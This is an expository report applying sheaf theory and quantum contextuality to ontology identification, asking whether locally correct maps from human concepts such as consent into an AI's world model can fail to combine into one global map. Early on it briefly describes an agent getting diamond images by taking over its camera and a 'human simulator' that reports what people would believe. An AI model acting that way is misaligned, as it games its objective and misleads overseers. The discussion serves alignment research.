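# When locally consistent maps from human concepts to an AI's world model admit no global map

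## The problem of finding human concepts in an AI's world model

Ontology identification is the problem of finding the things people care about inside an artificial agent's description of the world. People state goals in human terms, such as diamonds, patients or promises. An AI plans with a world model, which consists of states that represent the world and rules for how those states change, and nothing guarantees that any part of that model corresponds to a diamond or a promise. A concept map would connect the two. It is a rule that takes a state of the world model and returns the value of a human concept in that state. Finding a concept map that works in one kind of situation may be far easier than finding one that works in all of them. Sheaf theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when local descriptions combine into a global one, gives a precise way to ask whether the local maps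 could all be correct even though no global map agrees with all of them.

### Diamonds and corridors

The usual example is an agent whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses this goal because it seems precise. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The goal involves no dispute about values, and the agent may have unlimited computing power. Even so, the programmers may not know what the universe is fundamentally made of, so their definition of carbon may rest on incomplete physics. Or they may know exactly what diamond is but not where the agent's model represents it.

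This problem appears in its purest form in AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts the next input. A successful program may well contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, but there is no general rule for working out from arbitrary code how many diamonds the room contains. Asking the agent for camera images of diamonds doesn't help, since it can get those by taking over the camera.

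Suppose instead that the programmers allow only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, with carbon as a basic type. Now they can write the counting rule directly. The real universe, however, follows nuclear and quantum physics, and the agent will see experimental results that no simple atomic universe produces. Its best remaining hypothesis is that the universe contains an enormous computer built from classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe that houses the computer.

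Common sense suggests that the agent should decide that carbon "really" means a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. A realistic agent would probably need one long before it discovered new physics, because even a better way of representing diamonds in its model would break the old rule. Rebinding also involves value judgements. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more than carbon-12, counts as carbon. People face a similar decision about chimpanzees, whose brains share some but not all of the parts that make up a human person.

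De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces its ontology (its model of the environment) and its utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the old model, has no clear meaning on the new one. De Blanc proposed a map φ that sends each state of the new ontology to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which translates a new state into the old ontology and then looks up its utility. De Blanc chose φ together with a map in the other direction, so that each model, translated through the two maps, matches the other's predictions about movements and observations as closely as possible.

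De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, wants to be at the right end, and then learns that there are five cells. In the best of ten computer searches, φ mapped the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, which is the desired result. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. It still establishes the direction of a concept map, which, like φ, runs from the unfamiliar model back to the familiar terms.

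A causal model makes "the rules by which states change" exact. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of the others. A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of one or more variables with constants and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For example, in a model where a signature causes a hospital to schedule an operation, we can intervene by setting "signed" to yes and use the model to work out the consequences. We can therefore require a concept map to give correct readings after interventions as well as in undisturbed states. The theory of causal abstraction spells out this requirement.

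### A map that is right in one setting

Diamond has one definition everywhere, but consent, a concept people would want an AI to get right, does not obviously have one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent in a clinic counts as sufficiently informed when a patient with the capacity to decide has received full disclosure, understands it and agrees voluntarily on that basis. The patient can also withdraw consent, which usually makes it illegitimate to go ahead with an invasive procedure. In most commercial transactions, by contrast, the law does not require the seller to disclose everything relevant and check that the buyer has understood it. Someone who has signed a contract to sell a car also cannot withdraw consent the next morning.

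Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, argues that consent in close relationships, such as families and friendships, matters partly because it gives each person control over what others may do, and partly because each person recognises the other's consent and takes it as a constraint in deciding how to act. Healey imagines a wife who can raise a physical barrier against her husband at will. She has all the control she could want, but the marriage is still in serious trouble if she has to use the barrier. Some medical practices, which their supporters describe as Confucian, go further and give decisions about a patient's care to the family.

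A map for the concept of consent, built and checked in clinics, might use disclosure, understanding and the absence of any later refusal as its criteria. Applied to car sales, it would classify many ordinary purchases as lacking consent. The map is valid for states in clinics but not in car sales. Here, a context is a region of states on which one concept map is valid.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out the opposing view that a single principle underlies consent in medicine, politics and elsewhere, which would mean that current practice in at least one of these domains is misguided. Even if consent does vary, that alone is no great obstacle, because a map can contain one clause for clinics and another for car dealers. The difficulties start where contexts overlap, and they are easier to describe using tables before returning to AI.

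### Tables that share columns

*Relational Databases and Bell's Theorem* (Abramsky, 2012) starts from a bank's records, with columns for branch, account number, customer and balance. Suppose that the bank keeps no complete table. One office has a table of account numbers and customers, and another has a table of account numbers and balances, so the two tables share the account number column.

Here a context is a set of columns that appear together in one table or, in the application to concepts, a set of concepts that somebody can assess together. The contexts form a cover if they jointly include every column. A section is one row, an assignment of a value to each column in a context. Restriction means deleting columns and merging any rows that have become identical. A presheaf is the bookkeeping for all of this: to every set of columns it assigns the possible data on those columns, and to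 every smaller set inside a larger one it assigns the restriction from larger to smaller. It has to satisfy two conditions. Deleting columns in two steps must give the same result as deleting them in one, and deleting none must change nothing. (Some of the applied literature, including the introduction by Ayzenberg, Gebhart and colleagues (2025), *Sheaf theory*, uses "restriction map" in a different sense, for maps that pass data upward from an element of an ordered structure to a larger one.)

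The partial tables are a compatible family if any two of them give the same result when restricted to the columns they share. For the bank, both offices must list exactly the same account numbers. Gluing the tables means finding one table on all the columns that restricts to every partial table. Such a table is called a global section, or a universal relation in database theory. If the tables contain probabilities, restriction means summing over the deleted columns, and a global section is a single joint distribution. A sheaf is a presheaf in which every compatible family glues in exactly one way.

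Two compatible tables can always be glued into a global table, because every row in the first office's table has at least one partner in the second's, so matching the rows on account number loses nothing. This isn't guaranteed for more than two tables. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) states that agreement between each pair of tables is necessary but not sufficient for a global table. Abramsky gives a test for any finite case, which is to collect every full row whose restriction to each context appears in that context's table. A global section exists exactly when this collection restricts back to all the partial tables, and the collection is then the largest global section.

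### Specker's triangle

The smallest interesting failure appears in a story from the mathematician Ernst Specker's *The logic of non-simultaneously decidable propositions* (1960). A seer at an Assyrian school of prophets does not want his daughter to marry, so he shows each suitor three closed boxes and asks which of them contain a gem. With three boxes and two possible answers, every prediction marks at least two boxes alike, and the seer tells the suitor to open two such boxes. One always turns out to be full and the other empty. Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman (2010), in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer*, point out that a suitor who guesses at random should succeed one time in four, so a long run of failures means that something is wrong with the assumption that each box has fixed contents. Eventually the daughter opens two boxes that her favourite suitor had marked differently,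 and his prediction is correct for both, but the third box will not open when she tries it.

Three yes-or-no concepts can take the place of the boxes. A hospital reviews decisions about the care of elderly patients, and its panels ask whether a decision was respectful of the patient's wishes (A), protective of the patient's health (B) and loyal to the family (C). Each panel considers two of these questions and cannot consider all three. It always finds that exactly one of its two concepts applies. The case is invented, and real decisions about care are often both respectful and protective, but its three tables are small enough to check by hand.

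| Context | Rows that occur |
|---|---|
| A and B | yes–no, no–yes |
| B and C | yes–no, no–yes |
| A and C | yes–no, no–yes |

Each table has rows, and the tables agree on their overlaps, because restricting any of them to a single concept leaves the same two possibilities, yes and no. They therefore form a compatible family. But with only two values, if A is unlike B and B is unlike C, then A must be like C, which the third table rules out. So none of the eight ways to assign yes or no to the three concepts fits all three tables. Abramsky's collection of full rows is empty, and an empty table does not restrict to the tables above, so there is no global section.

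Allowing probabilities doesn't produce a global map either. In the version that *Contextuality beyond the Kochen-Specker theorem* (2016) describes, a fair coin decides which of the two opened boxes holds the gem, so each concept applies half the time, whichever other concept it is paired with. The local distributions therefore still agree on every overlap. But any joint distribution over the eight assignments would produce at most two unlike pairs on average, and the data contain three. *A Proof of Specker's Principle* (2023) reaches the same conclusion from the probabilities of the single concepts. No joint distribution can give each of three mutually exclusive concepts a probability of one half, because the probabilities would add up to more than one.

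Specker drew the lesson that implication need not be transitive when propositions cannot all be tested together. Here, "respectful" implies "not protective", and "not protective" implies "loyal", yet "respectful" implies "not loyal". No one ever observes a contradiction, because that would take a verdict on all three concepts at once. Liang and colleagues point out that if anyone could open all three boxes together, at least two would have to match. Anyone who holds that each reading reveals a property that was already there must let that property depend on which other concept is read with it, so that whether a decision counts as respectful depends on whether the panel also asks about protection or about loyalty.

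Abramsky's *Contextuality* (2020) describes such data as "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent" and compares them to the Penrose tribar, a drawing of a triangular beam whose corners could each exist as solid objects, though the whole could not. *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015) describes the same pattern in quantum physics, where it is called contextuality. The pattern also occurs in databases and in constraint problems with no solution.

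### Disagreement, missing extension and ambiguity

Other problems can be mistaken for this pattern. The most common is that two local maps disagree where they overlap. For example, someone signs and pays for cosmetic surgery, then has second thoughts on the morning of the operation. Under the clinic map there is no consent, while under the marketplace map there is a binding agreement. The two maps may concern different things, the operation and the bill, and more careful definitions might reconcile them. Until someone does that, the family of maps is not compatible, and it makes no sense to ask whether they glue into a global map. An AI that gives contradictory answers about consent in two settings has shown only this kind of disagreement.

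The opposite problem is ambiguity, where too many global maps fit. Suppose one table shows only that A can be yes or no, and another shows the same for B. A full table in which A and B always match restricts to both of them, and so does one in which they always differ. In alignment research, the well-known case is the choice between two translations from an AI's model into human terms. *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, an essay on this kind of translation, contrasts a "human simulator", which predicts what people would think given the AI's observations, with a "direct translator", which correctly translates what the AI knows. The two give identical answers wherever people judge correctly, so examples of correct human judgement cannot distinguish them. De Blanc's corridor program had a milder, related problem when its searches settled on several different local optima, but the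 quality of fit gave a reason to prefer one.

In Specker's triangle, the local tables agree perfectly but no global table fits them, so the problem is neither disagreement nor ambiguity. Better definitions on the overlaps would not help, and more panels, each judging two concepts, would only reproduce the same three tables. Disagreement and ambiguity are familiar difficulties in teaching an AI what people value, but it is much less clear whether the missing extension is a real difficulty as well. Suppose we have a set of human value concepts, a cover of that set by contexts, and for each context a concept map that is correct there and agrees with the others on every overlap. Can it happen that no single concept map on the AI's world model restricts to all of them?

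## How sheaf theory describes quantum contextuality

Quantum physics has the best-understood examples of local data that agree on every overlap and still have no global section. Physicists can measure some properties of a particle together but not others, so their experiments produce partial tables and never a complete one. Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011) showed in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality* that two long-standing puzzles about these experiments have the same form, in which the partial tables do not glue into a complete one. The puzzles are non-locality, where distant particles show correlations that no shared instructions could produce, and contextuality, where a measurement cannot simply reveal a value that was already there. The definitions use no quantum mechanics, so we can also apply them to data about concepts. A context here is a set of measurements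 that someone can make together.

### Measurements, events and distributions

A measurement scenario consists of a finite set X of measurements, a set O of possible outcomes, and a cover of X by contexts, which are sets of measurements that can be made together. Abramsky and Brandenburger list only the largest contexts, because any smaller set of measurements from a context can also be made together. *Effect-valued measurement models and contextuality* (Abramsky and Stinchcombe, 2026) includes the smaller contexts too. For a finite X, the two conventions are equivalent.

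The event sheaf ℰ sends each set U of measurements to the set of all functions from U to O. Each function is a section over U, like a row in the bank's tables, with measurements as the columns. If U contains two measurements with two outcomes each, ℰ(U) has four elements.

ℰ is a sheaf. If we pick one section for each context and they all agree on the overlaps, then each measurement has the same outcome in every context that contains it. The list of those outcomes is the only global section that restricts to the sections we picked.

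Experiments give frequencies, however, and frequencies behave differently. For each context C, repeated runs produce a probability distribution e_C on ℰ(C). As before, we restrict a distribution d to a smaller set U by summing:

d|U(s) = the sum of d(s′) over all sections s′ on the larger set with s′|U = s.

An empirical model is a compatible family of these distributions, meaning that e_C and e_C′ have the same restriction to C ∩ C′ for every two contexts C and C′. A global section is a distribution on ℰ(X) whose restriction to every context C is e_C, and an empirical model without one is contextual. Abramsky and Stinchcombe point out that compatible assignments of definite outcomes always glue into a global assignment, so contextuality becomes possible only when distributions replace definite outcomes.

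The weights in a distribution can come from any commutative semiring, a number system with addition and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction. Non-negative real numbers give ordinary probabilities. The Boolean values 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 1, show only whether an outcome is possible. Allowing any real number gives signed "probabilities", which may be negative. The same data can have a global section with one kind of weight and none with another.

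### Alice, Bob and four measurements

In the standard example, two experimenters in different places, Alice and Bob, each receive one particle from a pair. Alice measures either a or a′, and Bob measures either b or b′. Each measurement gives 0 or 1. Their choices give four contexts, and each row of the following table shows the distribution of outcomes for one context, with Alice's outcome first.

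| Context | 0,0 | 0,1 | 1,0 | 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a with b | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| a′ with b | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| a with b′ | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| a′ with b′ | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

These numbers are quantum predictions, which Constantin (2015) derives in *Sheaf-Theoretic Methods in Quantum Mechanics and Quantum Information Theory* from an entangled pair of two-level particles, each measured at a chosen angle. If the two angles differ by θ, both outcomes are 0 with probability ½cos²θ. Alice's angles are 0° for a and 30° for a′, and Bob's are 0° for b and −30° for b′. The angles for a′ and b′ are therefore 60° apart, which gives ½ × ¼ = 1/8 in the bottom left cell.

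The table is compatible. When Alice measures a, she gets 0 with probability 1/2 + 0 if Bob measures b, and with probability 3/8 + 1/8 if he measures b′. Both sums are 1/2, and the corresponding sums also agree for the other three measurements. Alice therefore cannot tell from her own results which measurement Bob chose. Physicists call this condition no-signalling, because without it Bob could send Alice a message at any distance by choosing what to measure. Abramsky and Brandenburger proved that quantum predictions satisfy it for any measurements whose contexts consist of commuting observables, even when all the measurements are on a single particle, in which case physicists often call it no-disturbance.

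*On Contextuality as a Feature of Logic and Probability Theory* (Ellingsen, 2026) gives an example of signalling. Alice opens one of two envelopes, A0 or A1, and Bob opens B0 or B1. Both find a 1 if they open A0 and B0, or A1 and B1. Otherwise, both find a 0. If Alice opens A0 and finds a 1, she knows that Bob opened B0. The restrictions of a single distribution always agree on overlaps, as *Sheaf-Theoretic Preparation Contextuality* (2026) also notes, so no global section can reproduce these results. Ellingsen therefore classes signalling data as contextual. Abramsky and Brandenburger exclude such data, which keeps a failure to glue separate from disagreement on overlaps.

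### Turning the question into linear equations

A global assignment gives an outcome to each of the four measurements, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of them. There are also 16 local sections, four in each of the four contexts. The incidence matrix M has a row for each local section and a column for each global assignment. An entry is 1 if the global assignment restricts to the local section, and 0 otherwise.

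Below, each global assignment is a string of four digits, the outcomes of a, a′, b and b′ in that order. The columns run from 0000 to 1111 in counting order, with a space after every fourth. The last column of the table contains the probabilities from Alice and Bob's experiment, which form a vector v.

| Local section | Row of M | v |
|---|---|---|
| a=0, b=0 | 1100 1100 0000 0000 | 1/2 |
| a=0, b=1 | 0011 0011 0000 0000 | 0 |
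| a=1, b=0 | 0000 0000 1100 1100 | 0 |
| a=1, b=1 | 0000 0000 0011 0011 | 1/2 |
| a′=0, b=0 | 1100 0000 1100 0000 | 3/8 |
| a′=0, b=1 | 0011 0000 0011 0000 | 1/8 |
| a′=1, b=0 | 0000 1100 0000 1100 | 1/8 |
| a′=1, b=1 | 0000 0011 0000 0011 | 3/8 |
| a=0, b′=0 | 1010 1010 0000 0000 | 3/8 |
| a=0, b′=1 | 0101 0101 0000 0000 | 1/8 |
| a=1, b′=0 | 0000 0000 1010 1010 | 1/8 |
| a=1, b′=1 | 0000 0000 0101 0101 | 3/8 |
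| a′=0, b′=0 | 1010 0000 1010 0000 | 1/8 |
| a′=0, b′=1 | 0101 0000 0101 0000 | 3/8 |
| a′=1, b′=0 | 0000 1010 0000 1010 | 3/8 |
| a′=1, b′=1 | 0000 0101 0000 0101 | 1/8 |

Let x be a list of 16 unknown weights, one for each global assignment. The top row of M gives the equation x₀₀₀₀ + x₀₀₀₁ + x₀₁₀₀ + x₀₁₀₁ = 1/2, because these are the four assignments in which a and b are both 0. The full set of 16 equations is Mx = v. The global sections are exactly the solutions in which no weight is negative. In this scenario the weights sum to 1 because the four equations for any one context add up to that. For covers in general, we add the requirement that the weights sum to 1 as an extra row of ones.

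M depends only on the scenario, so we can reuse it for any data from the same four contexts by changing v. Finding a non-negative solution, or showing that none exists, is a linear programming problem, which the open-source Python package in *ConteXtuAlity* (2026) solves automatically. The method is limited by the size of M, which would have more than a million columns for 20 yes-or-no measurements.

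### Bell: the probabilities conflict

Alice and Bob's table has no global section, and Abramsky and Brandenburger need only four of the equations to prove it. Consider the global assignments in which a and b are both 0. Their weights must add up to 1/2. Each of these assignments also satisfies at least one of the following:

- a′ is 1, so it contains the pair a′=1, b=0, which has probability 1/8.
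- b′ is 1, so it contains the pair a=0, b′=1, which has probability 1/8.
- a′ and b′ are both 0, and this pair also has probability 1/8.

If no weight is negative, the total is at most 3/8. That is less than 1/2, so the equations have no solution.

This is a proof of Bell's theorem, John Bell's 1964 result that no local hidden-variable theory can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Physicists usually prove it with an inequality, and the bound of 3/8 can be rearranged, using no-signalling, into one that Clauser and Horne derived in 1974. For this table, Constantin calculates a value of 9/8 for the quantity that inequality bounds, which is at most 1 in any local hidden-variable theory.

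The conflict disappears if we ask only which outcomes are possible. The only impossible outcomes in the table are those where a and b differ. The eight global assignments with a = b avoid these outcomes, and together they restrict to every possible outcome in every context. The data therefore have a global section with Boolean weights, which record only whether an outcome is possible, as *Polyteam logics for quantum contextuality* (2026) also notes. This kind of contextuality is probabilistic, the weakest of three grades.

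### Hardy: one possible outcome fits nowhere

For the next grade, we only need to know whether each outcome is possible, not its probability. The following table shows this for a model by the physicist Lucien Hardy.

| Context | 0,0 | 0,1 | 1,0 | 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a with b | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a′ with b | no | yes | yes | yes |
| a with b′ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| a′ with b′ | yes | yes | yes | no |

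Suppose Alice and Bob measure a and b and both get 0, which the first row allows. Since b is 0, the second row means that Alice would have got 1 if she had measured a′ instead. Since a is 0, the third row means that Bob would have got 1 if he had measured b′ instead. But the last row rules out a′ and b′ both being 1, so no global assignment that fits the table includes a=0, b=0, even though that outcome sometimes occurs.

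*Computational Algebraic Topology Topic B*, an Oxford lecture by Abramsky, defines data as logically contextual when at least one possible local section extends to no global assignment consistent with the support. Such data are also probabilistically contextual. In Hardy's table, for example, the outcome a=0, b=0 has positive probability, and a global section would have to give that probability to global assignments that include the outcome and fit the table, but there are none. Logical contextuality in a scenario of this size requires at least three impossible outcomes. Hardy's table has exactly three, but Bell's has only two and so is not logically contextual.

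Other outcomes in Hardy's table do extend to global assignments. For example, a=1, a′=0, b=1, b′=0 fits all four rows. Ellingsen gives another case, in which Alice and Bob always get matching results in three of the contexts, and all four outcomes are equally likely in the fourth. Only two global assignments fit, all zeros and all ones, so the differing results that occur half the time in the fourth context don't extend to any global assignment.

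### Popescu and Rohrlich: nothing fits

Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich proposed the third table in 1994 to show that correlations could be stronger than quantum mechanics allows and still obey no-signalling. Physicists call the table the Popescu-Rohrlich (PR) box.

| Context | 0,0 | 0,1 | 1,0 | 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a with b | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| a′ with b | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| a with b′ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
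| a′ with b′ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each measurement gives 0 half the time, whatever the other person measures, so the table is compatible. However, filling in all four outcomes at once leads to a contradiction. Suppose a is 0. In the first row b must equal a, so b is 0. In the second row a′ must equal b, so a′ is 0. In the last row a′ and b′ must differ, so b′ is 1. But in the third row b′ must equal a, which is 0. Starting with a = 1 leads to the same contradiction with the digits swapped. None of the 16 global assignments fits, so the data are strongly contextual, like Specker's triangle.

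The three grades can be compared in a drawing that places the four measurements at the corners of a square, with each side joining two measurements in the same context. Two dots above each corner represent the outcomes 0 and 1, and a line joins two dots if those outcomes can occur together. A global assignment is a closed loop that passes over each corner once. *On Possibilistic Conditions to Contextuality and Nonlocality* (2020) explains that every line in Bell's model belongs to such a loop. In Hardy's model, one line belongs to none. In the PR box, a path that starts at 0 and goes once around the square ends at 1, and must go around again to return to 0. *Two Forms of Inconsistency in Quantum Foundations* (2017) compares this to a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist.

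Abramsky and Brandenburger proved that data are strongly contextual exactly when their contextual fraction is 1, which means that no mixture that reproduces the data can include any non-contextual part. *A Logical Formalism of Hardy-type Paradox* (2026) gives a similar result about arguments like the one for Hardy's table. The success probability of such an argument is the chance of getting the outcome that leads to the contradiction, and data are strongly contextual exactly when some such argument has a success probability of 1.

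Quantum mechanics cannot produce a PR box. According to a result by Ray Lal that Abramsky and Brandenburger report, the PR box and its relabelled versions are the only strongly contextual no-signalling data with two parties, two measurements each and two outcomes per measurement. A quantum experiment with two measurements per party and two outcomes per measurement therefore needs at least three parties to be strongly contextual. In a well-known example by Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger, each of three people measures X or Y on one particle and gets +1 or −1. The product of their results is always +1 if all three measure X, and always −1 if one measures X and the other two measure Y. Suppose all six measurements had fixed values. Multiply together the three products that contain one X and two Ys. Each Y value appears twice and cancels, so the product of the three X values must be (−1)³ =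 −1, which contradicts the +1 they get when all three measure X.

### The Kochen-Specker theorem

The examples so far require the particles to be in a particular quantum state, but the Kochen-Specker theorem of 1967 shows strong contextuality for every state. *Warring Contextualities* (Bozzetto and Hance, 2026) states the theorem in terms of directions in three-dimensional space. There is a finite set of vectors that can't be assigned 0s and 1s so that every three mutually perpendicular vectors in the set include exactly one 1. Each vector stands for a yes-or-no measurement, each perpendicular triple is a context, and quantum mechanics guarantees exactly one yes in each triple. The original proof used 117 vectors. A later version in four dimensions needs only 18, and we can check it by counting. It has nine contexts of four measurements, and every measurement belongs to exactly two contexts.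 If each context had exactly one yes, there would be nine in total. But each measurement with the answer yes is counted twice, so the total must be even. In sheaf terms, the outcomes that quantum mechanics allows for these measurements have no global section, whatever the state. Two-party experiments like Alice and Bob's can't give a theorem of this kind, because every joint outcome is possible in some quantum state.

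Abramsky and Stinchcombe's 2026 framework offers another way to treat all the states together. It assigns each outcome an "effect", a mathematical object that becomes a probability once we specify the state. A single model with these effects therefore produces a probability table for each state. The model has a global section exactly when the tables have global sections, or classical explanations, that fit together coherently across the states.

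Researchers also use "contextuality" for a different notion, introduced by Robert Spekkens in 2005, which covers the preparation of a system as well as its measurement. Bozzetto and Hance show that contextuality in Kochen and Specker's sense implies contextuality in Spekkens's sense, but not the other way round.

### Negative probabilities

All of these obstructions depend on the rule that weights cannot be negative. If we drop it, even the PR box has a global section. Abramsky and Brandenburger give one that uses only six of the global assignments:

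| a, a′, b, b′ | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 1/2 |
| 0110 | 1/2 |
| 1001 | 1/2 |
| 1010 | 1/2 |
| 0010 | −1/2 |
| 1000 | −1/2 |

The weights add up to 1. To find the probability of a=1, b=0, we add the weights of 1001 and 1000, which cancel to 0, as in the PR box. The other 15 probabilities also match the PR box, and none of them is negative.

Any no-signalling data have a signed global section, and counting dimensions shows why in the case of Alice and Bob. Their no-signalling table has 16 entries, but nine numbers determine them all: the total weight, the probability of 0 for each of the four measurements, and the probability of 0,0 in each of the four contexts. The remaining entries follow by subtraction. The incidence matrix has rank 9, so its columns span nine dimensions. Since each column is a no-signalling table, the columns span the whole space of such tables, and any no-signalling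 table is a sum of columns with real weights. Abramsky and Brandenburger proved the same for every cover and any finite number of outcomes. Conversely, data with a signed global section always obey no-signalling, because the section's restrictions agree on overlaps.

Abramsky and Brandenburger object to Richard Feynman's remark that the only difference between the classical and quantum worlds is that probabilities somehow seem to have to go negative. They argue that negative weights do not single out quantum mechanics, since such weights also allow the PR box. Negative weights also don't give a classical explanation, because no complete list of outcomes can occur minus half of the time. A signed global section therefore does not describe a population of cases with definite values.

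### Global sections and hidden variables

Before the sheaf-theoretic account, physicists usually asked whether a hidden variable, an underlying state unknown to the experimenters, could explain all the results. A hidden-variable model gives a probability for each possible value λ of this state and, for each λ, a distribution of outcomes in every context. Averaging these distributions over λ must reproduce the data.

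With no further conditions, such a model could reproduce anything. Abramsky and Brandenburger impose three:

- The probabilities of the values of λ do not depend on which measurements the experimenters choose.
- For a given λ, the distributions for different contexts agree on their overlaps, so the chance of each outcome of a measurement is the same in every context that contains it.
- For a given λ, the outcomes of different measurements are independent, so the probability of a joint outcome is the product of the separate probabilities. They call this factorizability.

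Their central theorem is that an empirical model has a global section if and only if a hidden-variable model that meets these conditions reproduces it. In *Connecting Quantum Contextuality and Nonlocality*, Sheng, Zhang and Chen (2026) use this equivalence as a single test of whether correlations are classical, in both Bell and Kochen-Specker experiments.

One direction of the proof is easy. Given a global section, let each global assignment be a value of λ, with the probability that the global section gives it. Each value of λ then fixes every outcome, regardless of context.

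In the other direction, some of the model's outcomes may be random even when λ is known. Since the outcomes are independent for a given λ, we can draw one for every measurement in X, including measurements that no one can make together. The probability of the complete list of outcomes for a given λ is the product of the separate probabilities. If we restrict this distribution to a context C, the probabilities for the measurements outside C add up to 1, leaving the model's distribution for C. Averaging over λ then gives a global section. A model with fixed outcomes can therefore explain any data that a random model of this kind can.

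A contextual empirical model can still have an underlying state. For the PR box, let λ be the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and let every measurement return λ, except that b′ returns the opposite value when Alice measures a′. This reproduces the whole table, and λ determines every outcome. But it fails the second condition, because for a given λ the result of b′ depends on what Alice measures. The states of an AI's world model could serve as λ, with concepts in place of measurements. Whether human concepts can be contextual in this sense depends on which of the three conditions a concept map must meet.

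## When concept maps can and cannot face such an obstruction

Whether correct local concept maps can fail to combine depends on what makes them local. Some maps are local because they work only in certain situations, such as clinics or car sales. Each context is then a region of states in the AI's world model, and maps that agree exactly on every overlap always combine. Data can also be local because people judge only a few concepts at a time. Each context is then a set of concepts, and judgements that agree on every overlap can still have no global section.

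### Contexts as regions of states

Suppose that the regions U₁, U₂ and so on together contain every state under discussion. For each region Uᵢ, a function fᵢ gives the value of some concept, such as consent, in every state of that region. Wherever two regions overlap, their functions give the same value. The functions then glue, and the proof takes three lines:

1. Every state s lies in at least one region Uᵢ, so let f(s) = fᵢ(s).
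2. If s also lies in Uⱼ, then fⱼ(s) = fᵢ(s), so it makes no difference which region we use.
3. Therefore f equals fᵢ on the whole of every Uᵢ, and no other function does, because its value in each state would have to be the same.

Abramsky and Brandenburger call the matching fact about measurement outcomes "quite trivial". The number and arrangement of the regions don't matter, and the values can be yes or no, degrees or probabilities. So once someone has settled the overlapping cases, such as cosmetic surgery that a patient has paid for and then refuses, a global map for consent exists. That map may be a long list of clauses and hard to find, and it gives no value for states outside all the regions.

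An obstruction needs something beyond plain functions that agree exactly. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Relabelling.** The maps may use different labels for the same distinctions, so that they match only after translation. The translations around a ring of regions may then fail to cancel out.
- **Tolerance.** If two maps put the risk of a treatment at 0.60 and 0.65 in the same state, no function equals both. Choosing either value stays within 0.05 of both, so a global map still exists if that is accurate enough. It may not exist if the map has to meet a stricter standard, or if the local maps use slightly different scales and the mismatches add up around a ring.
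- **A global condition.** We may want consent to change according to one rule everywhere. In a clinic, a refusal the next morning ends consent, but it does not cancel the sale of a car. The glued map is correct in both places, yet no single rule tells us what a refusal does to consent. The same problem arises whenever a concept map has to respect the dynamics of the AI's model.

### Contexts as sets of concepts

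In the invented hospital, each panel judges two of three concepts: respectful of the patient's wishes (A), protective of the patient's health (B) and loyal to the family (C). The local data are now the panels' tables of judgements. Two tables agree on an overlap if the judgements of the shared concept have the same frequencies in both.

Matching frequencies are a much weaker requirement than matching values in every state. Suppose that each decision carries a hidden mark, heads or tails, with equal probability, and that the panels respond as follows:

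| Panel | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | only A applies | only B applies |
| A and C | only A applies | only C applies |
| B and C | only C applies | only B applies |

These responses produce exactly the hospital's three tables, but the two panels that judge loyalty would give opposite verdicts on every decision. If we could see the marks, we would call this a disagreement on an overlap, and the gluing proof would not apply. But the panels agree perfectly if we see only the frequencies, and there is no global section.

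### The objection from definite states

An obvious objection to applying this to an AI is that a global map must exist. An AI that runs on an ordinary computer is in one definite state at a time, and a concept map gives a definite answer in that state, so we can write down its answers for A, B and C together.

A global map exists, but it may not match people's judgements. The hidden-variable theorem shows why, if we treat the AI's states as the hidden variable. A concept map meets the theorem's conditions if each state fixes every concept's value, and if neither these values nor the probabilities of the states depend on which concepts people are judging together.

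No context-free readout from a classical model can reproduce people's judgements in every context if those judgements are contextual. If one did, the judgements would have a global section, and contextual judgements have none.

The application of the theorem to an AI's states and human concepts is this report's own and does not come from published work on AI. The argument holds however detailed the model is, even if it includes every atom in the hospital. Random readouts that are independent of one another in each state do not avoid the obstruction, because the theorem also covers them. If the readouts share a source of randomness, we can count that source as part of the state.

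If the hospital assigns each case to one of the three panels at random, with equal probability, any such map gets at least a third of the reviews wrong. Each concept can take only two values, so in every state at least two of the three concepts have the same value, which contradicts the panel that judges those two. More training data or a more detailed model would not lower that minimum.

A context-dependent readout can get every review right. The table of heads and tails is an example, since it uses both the mark and the panel to determine the verdicts. A realistic AI could do the same by including the panel and its questions in its world model. The probabilities of the states would then depend on the context, which the theorem does not allow, and the AI could predict every panel perfectly. But "loyal" would no longer describe the decision alone. The map would need the reviewing panel as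 an input, and we would have no obvious reading for a decision that no panel reviews.

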